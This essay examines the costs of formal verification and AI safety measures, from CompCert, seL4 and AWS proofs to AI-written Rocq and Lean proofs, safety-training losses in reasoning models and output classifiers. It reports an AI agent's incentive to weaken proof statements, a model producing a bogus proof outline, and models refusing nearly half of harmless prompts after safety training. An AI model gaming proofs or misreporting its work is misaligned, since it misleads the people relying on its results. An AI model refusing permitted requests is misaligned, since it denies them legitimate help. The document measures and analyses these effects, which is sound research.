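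CompCert is usually compared with GCC, a widely used free compiler whose optimisation levels run from -O0 (almost none) to -O3 (aggressive). The CompCert manual makes the comparison at GCC's lower levels, and *Formally verified compilation*, published by AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, covers the highest. Monniaux (2023) tested an extended version of CompCert on an ARM Cortex-A53 in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler*.

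| Source | GCC setting | CompCert's code |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert manual | -O0 | About twice as fast |
| CompCert manual | -O1 | About 10% slower |
| Monniaux, extended version | -O2 | 10% more cycles on average, ranging from 23% fewer to 87% more |
| AbsInt | -O3 | 20% slower |

The averages hide large differences between programs. According to the manual, CompCert does worse on matrix calculations because it performs no loop optimisations. For example, when a loop adds a thousand numbers to one cell of a table, the cell's location in memory never changes, but without the right optimisation, the compiled code calculates it a thousand times.

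Monniaux and Six kept the proof effort for this optimisation low by splitting it into two simpler steps, each with its own short proof. The compiler first copies the loop body so that the first pass runs before the loop begins. It then looks for calculations in the loop that repeat earlier ones, and reuses the earlier results. Unproved code does much of the difficult work by proposing changes, which a proved checker accepts or rejects. A mistake in a proposal can make the compiled program slower, but not incorrect.

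In Monniaux's tests, these additions cut cycles by 16% on average and by 63% in the best case. The improved compiler still needed 10% more cycles than GCC -O2, so the average gap had previously been about 30%. Much of CompCert's speed penalty therefore existed because nobody had yet done the necessary proof work.

Whether CompCert slows software down depends on what users would otherwise have used. Makers of aircraft software often switch off almost all compiler optimisations because this makes the compiled code easier to certify. Compared with that baseline, which is close to GCC -O0, CompCert roughly halves the running time. But when developers adapted seL4 so that CompCert could compile it, the resulting kernel was too slow.

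The seL4 team instead proved that GCC's output matched the C code. In 2014 this proof did not yet work at every optimisation level above -O1, so users who wanted a guarantee about the machine code might have had to accept less optimisation.

### Proved code that runs faster

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has reported several cases in which proved code was faster than the code it replaced. One is RSA, an encryption method that computers use to sign messages. RSA multiplies very large numbers, and on Amazon's Graviton2 processor a multiplication takes about ten times as long as an addition. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster* describes how engineers used the Karatsuba method to replace some multiplications with additions.

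To multiply 23 by 14, the schoolbook method multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which takes four multiplications. Karatsuba needs three:

- 2 × 1 = 2
- 3 × 4 = 12
- (2 + 3) × (1 + 4) = 25

Subtracting the first two results from the third gives 11, and the answer is 2 × 100 + 11 × 10 + 12 = 322. The saving grows with longer numbers because the method can split each half again in the same way.

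The engineers also made the processor do several multiplications in parallel. They then proved that the new routines calculate the right answers. For 2,048-bit keys, signatures per second rose from 299 to 541, or 81%. The gains were 33% for 3,072-bit keys and 94% for 4,096-bit keys.

A tool that automatically rearranges instructions produced an even faster version, raising the gain for 3,072-bit keys to 46%, but Amazon had not put it into use because proving it correct was too difficult. The proved version therefore produced about 9% fewer signatures per second than the fastest one available (1.33 ÷ 1.46 ≈ 0.91), so the performance tax was positive by that comparison, although it was negative compared with Amazon's old code.

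Slides from AWS (2024) show an even larger gain, 98%, for the main operation of Curve25519, another encryption method. But the previous code came from Fiat Crypto, which generates code together with a proof, according to another AWS presentation (2024). Both versions had proofs, so the gain came from better optimisation and does not measure the effect of verification.

In AWS's *An unexpected discovery*, Byron Cook, who founded the company's verification group, argues that such gains are common. AWS rebuilt the software that decides whether to allow each of the more than 1.2 billion requests its services receive per second, and proved the new version correct. The engineers then removed redundant work and simplified how the program compares text, rerunning the proofs after each change. The final version was 50% faster than the software it replaced.

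Cook gives two reasons. Engineers fix bugs during verification, and some of those fixes speed up the code. They can also attempt optimisations that would otherwise be too risky or need months of review. Both reasons are plausible, but AWS compared new code with old code, and engineers who rewrote a 15-year-old program without proving anything would probably make it faster too. The examples show that proved code can be very fast, but we do not know how fast the same engineers' unproved code would have been.

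### Checks while the program runs

Engineers can make a program check for an error as it runs instead of proving that the error can never happen. A common error in C++ is to read past the end of a list. If a list has ten items and the program tries to read the twelfth, ordinary C++ may return whatever is stored there in memory, and attackers can exploit this. A bounds check compares the requested position with the length of the list and stops the program if the position is too high.

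Google added such checks to the standard C++ library that its servers use. *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports an average performance loss of 0.30%. The loss is this small partly because compilers can remove many of the checks. For example, when a loop goes through a list from the first item to the last, the compiler can tell that every position is valid. Google's engineers found one unnecessary check whose removal cut the loss from 0.35% to 0.30%.

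One critic suggested online that inefficient code elsewhere might make the slowdown look smaller than it is, since an extra check adds little time to a program that is already waiting for something else. Chandler Carruth, a Google engineer, replied that the figure covers the company's whole main production fleet. A small number of very heavily used services dominate that average, and large teams work full-time to remove inefficiencies from them.

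A better reason for caution is that Google's 0.30% figure leaves out some of the checks that would have slowed its software the most. After a careful review, engineers could use unchecked access in a handful of places where speed was critical. Five services opted out entirely, according to a passage from *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) quoted by the C++ expert Herb Sutter. The checks also cover only the library's own data structures, so C++ programs can still misuse memory in other ways.

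In return for this slowdown, Google found over 1,000 bugs and expects to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 each year. A common type of crash became 30% less frequent. Development took less work than formal verification usually does, but the rollout took more than a year, and engineers had to fix hundreds of bugs that the checks revealed in tests.

A bounds check makes an error less harmful but does not correct it. A program that tries to read the twelfth item in a list of ten still stops, and its user loses the service. A proof that the program never does this would make the check unnecessary. The main difference in the resources they need is that a proof takes work once, plus upkeep, while a check takes computing time on every run, as does a safety classifier that screens an AI model's answers.

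### Designs that are easier to verify

The largest runtime penalty among these systems comes from Cogent, the language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof. Its developers wrote two file systems in it and compared them with handwritten C versions. According to Heiser's post on microkerneldude, the Cogent versions read and wrote data at essentially the same rate but used about twice as much processor time.

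Both results can be true if the storage device limits the speed. Suppose the processor is busy 20% of the time with the C version and 40% with the Cogent version. It is mostly idle in both cases, so files transfer equally fast. The Cogent version's extra processor use slows work only when other programs need the processor, or when a faster storage device makes the processor the bottleneck.

Heiser attributed part of the extra work to needless copying of data, which the team had wrongly expected the C compiler to remove. He thought a better Cogent compiler could fix the problem, so the factor of two reflects the tools of 2016 and is not a permanent feature of the approach.

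Verification also affected which features seL4 has. Comparing seL4 with unverified kernels from the same family helps separate the effects of verification from those of ordinary design choices. The table draws on Heiser and Elphinstone's history of these kernels.

| Feature | seL4 | Unverified relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Long messages | Left out | NOVA and Fiasco.OC also left them out |
| Assembly code for fast messages | Replaced with C | OKL4 also dropped it, because it was costly to maintain |
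| Interchangeable schedulers | One fixed scheduler | Fiasco.OC lets users choose |
| Several processor cores working in the kernel at once | Avoided as far as possible | NOVA and Fiasco.OC use techniques designed for it |

Developers of unverified kernels also gave up long messages and assembly code, so seL4 probably lost little there because of verification. The restriction on multiple cores is more serious. When two cores run kernel code at the same time, either can change data that the other is using, and a proof has to cover every possible order of their steps. Two sequences of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

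The 2014 proof covered a kernel running on one core. On a chip with four equal cores, a single verified kernel could use at most a quarter of the processing power. The team had an experimental multicore version and a formal argument that extended much of the proof to it. One option was a lock that lets only one core into the kernel at a time. This wastes little time when a few cores share a chip, because most calls to the kernel are short. In 2016 Heiser and Elphinstone still listed multicore processors as an unresolved problem for verified kernels.

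Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need a response, raise a similar difficulty. Klein and colleagues explain that seL4 mostly keeps them off while kernel code is running and checks for them at a few points during long operations. Adding more of these points would let the kernel respond faster but complicate the proof. Other kernels in the family also keep interrupts off most of the time, because this improves average speed.

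Heiser and Elphinstone conclude that verification had "no significant drawbacks" and consistently led to cleaner designs. They helped design the kernel and judged it by its design goals of being small, general and fast at sending messages. A customer who needed one verified kernel to manage all four cores would have had reason to disagree.

### When a small percentage costs more than a proof

Whether a runtime penalty matters depends on how much computing it applies to. Suppose a company can either prove a 10,000-line component correct or protect it with checks that add 0.3% to its server bill. At about $400 per line, roughly what seL4 cost to design, write and verify, the proved component would cost $4 million. The annual bill at which the two options cost the same is

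break-even bill = cost of proof ÷ (overhead × years of use)

Over five years, the checks would cost as much as the proof if the annual bill were $4 million ÷ (0.003 × 5), or about $267 million. With an annual bill of $10 million, the checks would cost $150,000, far less than the proof. With a bill of $1 billion, they would cost $15 million, almost four times as much as the proof.

| Addition to the server bill | Break-even bill per year |
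|---|---|
| 0.3% | $267 million |
| 1% | $80 million |
| 10% | $8 million |

The percentage has to apply to the whole server bill. If the component accounts for 5% of the servers' work, making it 10% slower adds 0.5% to the bill, so the break-even bill is $160 million. The calculation also leaves out the cost of maintaining the proof, which would raise the break-even bill.

The result is very different for Google's checks, because they protect hundreds of millions of lines of code. Proving even 100 million lines at $400 a line would cost $40 billion. Avoiding a 0.3% overhead would recover that in five years only if a company spent about $2.7 trillion a year on servers. In practice the proof would cost even more, since proof effort grows faster than program size. On cost alone, proof can beat checks for a small component that runs constantly, but checks are better for a huge body of ordinary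 code.

### Paying for speed with proof

Small, heavily used components are also the ones engineers most want to optimise, and optimisation makes them harder to verify. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) describes this problem at Galois, a company that verifies encryption software for clients including AWS. A cloud service may run one encryption routine millions or billions of times per second, so tiny gains are valuable. Each optimisation moves the code further from the simple, obviously correct version and, roughly speaking, needs its own small theorem showing that the two versions are equivalent. Real encryption software contains dozens or hundreds of these optimisations. Tools can prove many of the theorems automatically, but many others need work by hand.

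Several of these projects traded speed against labour. The seL4 team wrote its C by hand to keep the kernel fast, then spent about three person-years proving that code correct. Cogent's developers automated the corresponding proof and accepted a higher processor load. CompCert became faster when Monniaux and Six did more proof work, and Amazon held back its fastest RSA code because the proof was too hard.

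The link is weaker when engineers want a more limited guarantee. Google's bounds checks needed no proofs and added little runtime overhead, but they establish much less than a proof of correctness. The link is also weaker when the old code was slow, as AWS found when its authorisation software became both faster and better assured, though AWS still had to pay for the proof.

A runtime figure therefore partly reflects how much work a team was willing to do, so any estimate of the total burden of verification should take runtime and effort from the same project. Combining seL4's speed with Cogent's lower proof effort would understate the burden for either team.

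## Proofs written by AI: how the cost of verification has changed since 2025

AI models can now do much of the expert work that has made proofs expensive. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this would completely change the economics of formal verification. Language models often make things up, but that does little harm in a proof, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again.

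Within a year, AI had written proofs about hundreds of real programs. Proofs have become far cheaper, but the cost of deciding what to prove has not fallen as much, and ordinary code has become cheaper too.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The broadest evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its partner Theorem, a verification start-up. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents security proofs that Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

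The libraries already had fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library, as if the bytes were a file or a message, and checks whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs these tests continually with varied inputs. This finds many bugs, but it can't try every input. Trying all of the roughly 18 quintillion possible eight-byte inputs would take about 585,000 years at a million tests per second.

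Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a statement about all inputs:

1. They compiled the fuzz test and the library code it uses into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a public specification.
2. They expressed the test's expected outcome as a theorem. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. (An assertion is a check that programmers put in the code for something that should always be true.)
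3. Claude wrote a proof of the theorem in Rocq, using a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux.
4. Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accepted or rejected it.

If the program has a bug, the theorem is false and no proof exists. Suppose a library reads a number from a file and then copies that many bytes into a space with room for 100. The proof must show that the number is at most 100 when copying starts. If nothing in the code guarantees this, the proof gets stuck at that line, and the failed step points to an input that would cause a crash. Claude can then add a check to the code and resume the proof. It may get stuck again further on, so the work alternates between proving and patching.

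In this way Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), published by the Russian technology news site OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A proof completed after such a fix applies only to the fixed version, so it gives no guarantee to anyone still running the old one.

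Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, the places where a test calls into a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET puts the total length at about 180 million lines of Rocq, including about 600,000 lines for one program of 18,000 machine instructions. All the seL4 proofs together were about as long as that one program's proof by 2017, after more than a decade of work.

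### What the theorems leave out

The theorems are much weaker than the one about seL4. A program that decompressed every file into an empty one would satisfy them, since it would never crash. They also cover only the part of a library that the fuzz test uses, so if a test opens images but never saves them, the proof doesn't cover the code that saves them.

The mathematical model also simplifies the computer. Each program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and all its library code built in. OpenNET lists multithreading, code loaded while the program runs, and hardware faults as risks that the proofs don't cover. These exclusions matter for cost because concurrency makes proofs much harder, as the seL4 team found with multicore processors.

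The new proofs are stronger in one respect than seL4's was in 2009. The seL4 team had to assume that the compiler was correct, while Anthropic and Theorem proved facts about the compiled program itself, so a compiler bug could not invalidate their proofs. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that the same processor model works for programs written in any language. But he considers the part that people still have to trust "huge", because it includes the models of both the processor and Linux.

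Claude did prove stronger properties of a few programs. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covered a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

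Even the length of the Signal proof is uncertain. DeepMind's summary puts it at over three million lines and EconoTimes at about 6.5 million. As with xv6, the number of lines is a poor measure of cost, so measuring the computation used is better.

### What a proof costs in tokens

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Each of the Anthropic and Theorem proofs took over 100 million tokens. For Claude Opus 5.5, a million output tokens cost $20 and a million cached input tokens cost $0.20. Cached input is text the model has already processed and is reading again, which an agent does constantly during a long proof.

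If all 100 million tokens were cached input, the bill would be

100 × $0.20 = $20

and if they were all output, it would be

100 × $20 = $2,000

The actual cost of the 100 million tokens lies between the two, and the length of the finished proof allows a rough guess. If Claude wrote 600,000 lines at ten tokens each, those six million output tokens would cost $120. The other 94 million tokens would add about $19 as cached input, for a total of about $140. The reasoning and failed attempts that Claude also had to write would raise this total, but Claude may have generated repetitive lines with scripts, which would lower it.

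Across 239 entry points, the range is about $5,000 to $480,000. That leaves out several other costs.

The largest cost is probably people's time. Anthropic's post has 15 authors. If all 15 had worked full-time for four weeks, they would have spent about 1.15 person-years, or $160,000 at the labour rate in seL4's 2014 accounts. That is about $670 per entry point, though an AI company's staff probably cost several times the seL4 rate. The true figure could be much lower if most authors worked part-time, or higher if "a few weeks" excludes the time spent building the tools.

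Somebody also had to build the models of RISC-V and Linux, along with whatever proof libraries Claude used. Later projects can reuse this work, as they can the tools that took nine person-years to build for seL4. Failed proofs also cost money, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of targets it could not prove. If half of all attempts failed after using as many tokens as the successful ones, counting the failures would double the cost of each successful proof. The maintainers of the libraries also have to review Claude's patches, and each new version of a library needs a new or repaired proof.

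seL4's theorem covers far more than the absence of crashes, so it would be misleading to compare a few hundred dollars with the 20 person-years that people spent verifying seL4. Many of the invariants that took up so much of the seL4 team's time would be unnecessary for showing that a file reader never crashes.

The xv6 kernel is a better comparison, although its proof is also weaker than seL4's. The two researchers who verified it spent at most about half a person-year on the work, including the framework. That labour would cost about $78,000 at seL4's rate. The cost of their AI agents is harder to estimate, but one way is to use the number of tokens per line in an AI-written mathematical proof. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens for 13 million lines of Lean, another proof assistant, or about 460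 tokens per line. At that rate, xv6's 1.6 million lines of proof would have taken about 740 million output tokens, which would cost $15,000 at Opus 5.5 prices.

A kernel proof may now cost around $100,000, whereas verifying seL4 cost about $2.8 million, including its tools. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of several, because a line of number theory may take far more thought than a line about a kernel. But even at five times the price, the xv6 proof would have cost less than a fifth as much as seL4's.

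### Benchmarks and an estimate from industry

On benchmarks, models have become good at writing proofs when someone else supplies the specification. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested models on 423 specifications in Lean. For each one, the model had to write a program and prove that the program met the specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% of them with a limit of 50 model calls per problem.

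Yao first repeated the benchmark's original procedure, in which a model without extended reasoning revises its answer a limited number of times, and found that newer American closed models did about as well as their predecessors. Results improved greatly when the model worked as an agent that could search Lean's mathematics library and check its attempts as it went, and they kept improving as the budget grew. Other experiments from 2026 also support the conclusion that agents currently do best when they run the checker after each change and respond to its errors.

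Yao also had one agent direct several others and choose which of their attempts to continue. This solved more of the moderately difficult problems and used fewer tokens, but a single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest problems.

Each specification in the benchmark describes a small, separate task, while a kernel's parts depend on one another, so a score of 95% does not mean that AI can verify 95% of the world's software. Yao concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks drawn from modern code. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models, so the benchmark may have little room left to measure progress.

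Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, offers one of the few before-and-after estimates for the same proof. Monad accepts transactions before it runs them, so a customer could run out of money before a fee is due. In July 2025 the company's engineers proved by hand that the fee for any accepted transaction can be paid, which took four person-weeks. In 2026 they wrote that they would not be surprised if AI agents could do more than 95% of the proof, cutting the time to less than one person-week.

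That would reduce labour by at least 75%, but the figure is an estimate, because nobody repeated the original proof under the same conditions, and it excludes the price of the tokens. The engineers did base it on some experience. In January 2026 they asked OpenAI's Codex to change the design so that customers could set their own reserve for fees, and Codex adapted the old model and proved the new version almost automatically.

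Category Labs found that agents often take days to complete proofs, even when they need little supervision, and can spend days trying to prove a false statement. When the engineers asked for a counterexample instead, the agent often found one immediately.

One of the company's own bugs shows how useful this can be. The 2025 proof covered a simplified model of Monad, and the real C++ code contained an error that the model did not. Monad runs transactions in parallel and reruns any whose assumptions turn out to be wrong. The new fee check read an account's balance without properly recording that its result depended on that balance, so Monad could miss a change made by another transaction. The error crashed one computer on a test network.

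Claude Opus 4.8 failed to find this bug in repeated trials when it had the code and the design document. Given a formal specification of the function, it first produced a bogus proof outline, but found the bug when the engineers asked for a counterexample. A team can therefore get part of the benefit of verification by writing a specification, without completing a proof, although Category Labs warns that it ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions.

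### Why specification is now the bottleneck

When one part of a job becomes much faster, the rest takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a project needs three weeks of specification and seven weeks of proof. If AI reduces the proof to half a week, the project takes 3.5 weeks, and specification rises from 30% of the work to 86%. Eliminating the remaining proof work would save only another half a week.

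Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification has already replaced proof as the bottleneck. Both write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells help with formal verification, so they have an interest in showing that expertise still matters. They also claim that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered. But even counting the Haskell prototype, specification took the seL4 team at most 2.5 person-years, compared with 11 for the kernel's own proofs. Specification has become the bottleneck because proofs now take less work, and because AI is less reliable at writing specifications than proofs.

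Tolmach and Klaus collect several measurements of how AI-written specifications can pass formal checks and still be wrong:

- An AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. 89.5% of its statements compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original meaning.
- Models wrote descriptions of real systems in TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave. The descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on conformance to the actual code.
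- Models wrote specifications for Verus, the Rust verification tool. Some left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. When other models judged these specifications, they missed a quarter of the failures.

If every faithful Lean statement compiled, about a third of the statements that compiled were wrong (1 − 60.5 ÷ 89.5 ≈ 32%). Errors accumulate when a system needs many specifications. If ten statements each had a 68% chance of being faithful, and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were right would be about 2%. The exact percentage matters less than the fact that a statement can pass the checker and still be wrong. That percentage should not be applied to today's software projects, because the measurements come from mathematics and from models that may already be out of date.

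The TLA+ failures were easy to overlook. Researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the Raft paper. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with how Etcd really works.

In another example, researchers gave a model the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model translated the claim into Lean but made x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so 3ˣ can never be 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51. Tolmach and Klaus note that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken a statement in ways like this.

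Even when the specification is sound, a proof depends on everything beneath the code. Ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib in Lean and proved that it worked. Someone later found a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that a compiled Lean program needs to run. The proof didn't cover that software. Proofs about a complete compiled program can avoid this gap because the runtime is part of the program, but they still depend on models of the processor and operating system.

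Testing can catch such errors with less work than having an expert read every definition. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running a formal model and the original program on the same random inputs and comparing the results. Anthropic and Theorem did something similar after Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it followed a formal description of Python's behavior. They ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases and that the differences were known edge cases. These tests can miss errors, but they need little human work.

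The effort of writing a specification also varies greatly between projects. Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of it by proving that programs do not crash, which can be specified in almost the same words for every program. For zlib they could start from a published standard. A new product has neither advantage. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, what happens if memory runs out, and which operations other parts of the program may interrupt. A model can suggest answers, but only the people who want the queue can say which are right. It is unclear whether anyone could write down such answers for an AI system's goals.

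### When both costs fall

AI also writes ordinary code, so it lowers the baseline as well as the cost of assurance. The multiplier depends on both:

cost multiplier = 1 + (specification + proof) ÷ ordinary engineering

Suppose that before AI, a component cost $1 million to engineer well, $200,000 to specify and $1.8 million to prove correct. The table shows how the multiplier changes when some of these costs fall.

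| Change | Ordinary engineering | Specification | Proof | Total | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,800,000 | $3,000,000 | 3.0 |
| Proof 10 times cheaper | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $1,380,000 | 1.4 |
| Everything 10 times cheaper | $100,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 | $300,000 | 3.0 |
| Code and proof 10 times cheaper | $100,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 | $480,000 | 4.8 |
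| Code 10 times cheaper, proof 100 times | $100,000 | $200,000 | $18,000 | $318,000 | 3.2 |

In the last row, the verified component costs about a tenth of what it used to, and the proof is almost free. The extra cost of assurance has fallen from $2 million to $218,000. But the multiplier is slightly higher than before, because the specification now costs twice as much as the ordinary engineering. A company that looked only at the multiplier would wrongly conclude that AI had not made verification more affordable.

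The dollar figure is more useful to a company with a fixed budget that wants to know whether it can afford a verified component. The multiplier matters more if a rival would spend the same amount on unverified features, since the money for one verified component would still buy about three ordinary ones.

Nobody seems to have measured how far the two costs have fallen for comparable software. Keles suggests that AI may have increased the volume of software tenfold and the volume of "formally verified software" a thousandfold. These loose guesses do not imply that the multiplier has fallen by a factor of 100, because they concern quantity rather than cost, verified software started from a tiny base, and many of the new proofs cover weak properties.

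The time verification takes may not change in the same way as its financial cost. Suppose a team used to spend four weeks writing a component and eight weeks proving it, so verification tripled the time. If an AI system now writes the code in an hour and the proof takes three days, the verified version takes 73 times as long as the unverified one. A three-day delay matters little for software that ships once a year, but it could lead a team that releases several changes a day to skip the proof.

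The unverified baseline may also become more expensive to maintain because, according to Anthropic's post, AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software. If a company has to spend another $100,000 on testing and emergency repairs to keep the unverified component safe, the baseline in the last row doubles to $200,000. If a proof made all of that extra work unnecessary, the verified version would still cost $318,000, and the multiplier would fall from 3.2 to 1.6. But the no-crash proofs rule out only some of the faults that attackers use, so most companies would still have to pay for part of the testing.

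## Costs measured on AI systems

Researchers have measured parts of the alignment tax directly, by adding a safeguard to an AI model and recording what it costs. The results range from about zero to a 100,000-fold increase in computing cost, depending mainly on the safeguard. Most measurements are of performance taxes. There are fewer figures for development and time-to-deployment taxes, partly because companies rarely publish them.

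A fair measurement of how a safeguard affects performance compares a model with the same model before the safeguard. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) does this across languages, defining the cost of safety training as the usefulness a model loses on harmless questions. Suppose a model's answers score 80 in English and 60 in Swahili before safety training, and 78 and 52 afterwards. The Swahili answers now score 26 points lower than the English ones, but safety training added only six points to a gap that was already 20.

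### Safety training and reasoning

The largest measured losses come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. They used two sets of answers: DirectRefusal, in which the model thinks briefly, always in the same words, and refuses, and SafeChain, in which it reasons at length before answering.

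Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, repeated the exercise on a smaller version of the model and tried to reduce the loss. They suspected that the loss came from the style of the training data, which other models had written, and that training on it pulled the target model away from its own way of reasoning. They therefore had the target model rewrite each example in its own words, then trained it on the rewrites. When a rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions, they used the original example instead.

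| Model | Safety data | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |
| s1.1-7B | None | 57.8 | 55.1% |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 1.2% |
| s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 1.9% |
| s1.1-7B | R1-ACT | 21.1 | 40.0% |
| s1.1-7B | R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 39.9% |

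The two studies used different reasoning tests, so the scores are comparable only within each model. R1-ACT is another set of safety examples, in which the model assesses how harmful a request is before it answers.

With DirectRefusal, the larger model lost 31 points. It had solved 12 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition before the safety training, and it solved four afterwards. It also scored below the 40.8 of the ordinary model from which other researchers had made s1.1-32B, so ten minutes of safety training removed more than all the reasoning training had added. With SafeChain, the model lost only seven points but still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the test questions.

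Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The later results make that less likely. Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples cut the loss from 39 points to nine, while the average score on three other safety tests fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. Much of the original tax therefore came from unsuitable data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

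### When the tax moves from reasoning to refusals

By November 2026, the loss of reasoning ability had nearly disappeared in some experiments. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that score well. Another AI model graded the safety of both the reasoning and the answer. The training also included mathematics and programming problems.

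Each training step shifts the model's parameters in some direction, and the direction that improves safety can conflict with the one that improves reasoning. The method removes the conflicting part. For example, a model might have only two parameters, where raising the first improves reasoning and changing the second doesn't affect it. If safety training would change them by −3 and +4, the method drops the −3 and keeps the +4. This is guaranteed to prevent any loss of reasoning only when the steps are very small. Larger steps may cause some loss, but it has an upper limit that falls as the steps get smaller.

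| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Average of five tests | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | Average of five tests | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | Average of five tests | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| 671 billion | General knowledge | 86.6 | 85.3 |

These changes are small enough to be partly chance. One of the five tests is a competition with 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, which is exactly what the smallest model gained on it.

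But after training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 47.7% of the harmless prompts in three tests, up from 4.7%. Sun and colleagues then added harmless examples to the training, which brought the rate down to 22.3%. The near-perfect reasoning result appears to come from the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores reported with it match that version's exactly. If so, no single version was shown to have both that reasoning result and the lower refusal rate.

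The tests consist of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, so the model would refuse far fewer than 22% of everyday requests. Refusing harmless questions is still a performance tax, and extra computation cannot recover the lost performance.

Some alignment methods seem to reduce performance very little. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text about well-behaved AI to the data from which a model first learns language, and reports only a marginal effect on general ability. *Thomson* (2026) describes changing the values expressed by open-weight models, whose parameters (weights) anyone can download. It reports essentially no loss of capability and a 0.8% loss on a refusal measure. However, the researchers tested those models with reasoning switched off, and Huang and Xie found the largest losses in reasoning.

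### Losing a dangerous ability

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly three trillion parameters. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company also trained a version with that material included, which allows an unusually direct comparison. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%.

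Moonshot wanted its model to be worse at hacking, so the loss of 9.5 points is not in itself a performance tax. If it were counted as one, a more effective safeguard would appear to impose a larger tax. The tax is whatever legitimate users, such as security engineers who test their own systems, lost along with the attackers, and the hacking score cannot separate the two groups. Comparing how well the two versions write ordinary software would help, but Moonshot's published coding score, 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, is for the released version only.

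The safeguard also achieved little in absolute terms. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% of the hacking tasks, and the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

### Classifiers that watch the conversation

A company can also leave the model unchanged and add a second system that checks its inputs and outputs. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers work this way. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and an AI model generates thousands of examples of each. Anthropic trains smaller models on these examples to recognise requests for help with, say, chemical weapons. The classifiers check the answer as the main model generates it and can stop it partway.

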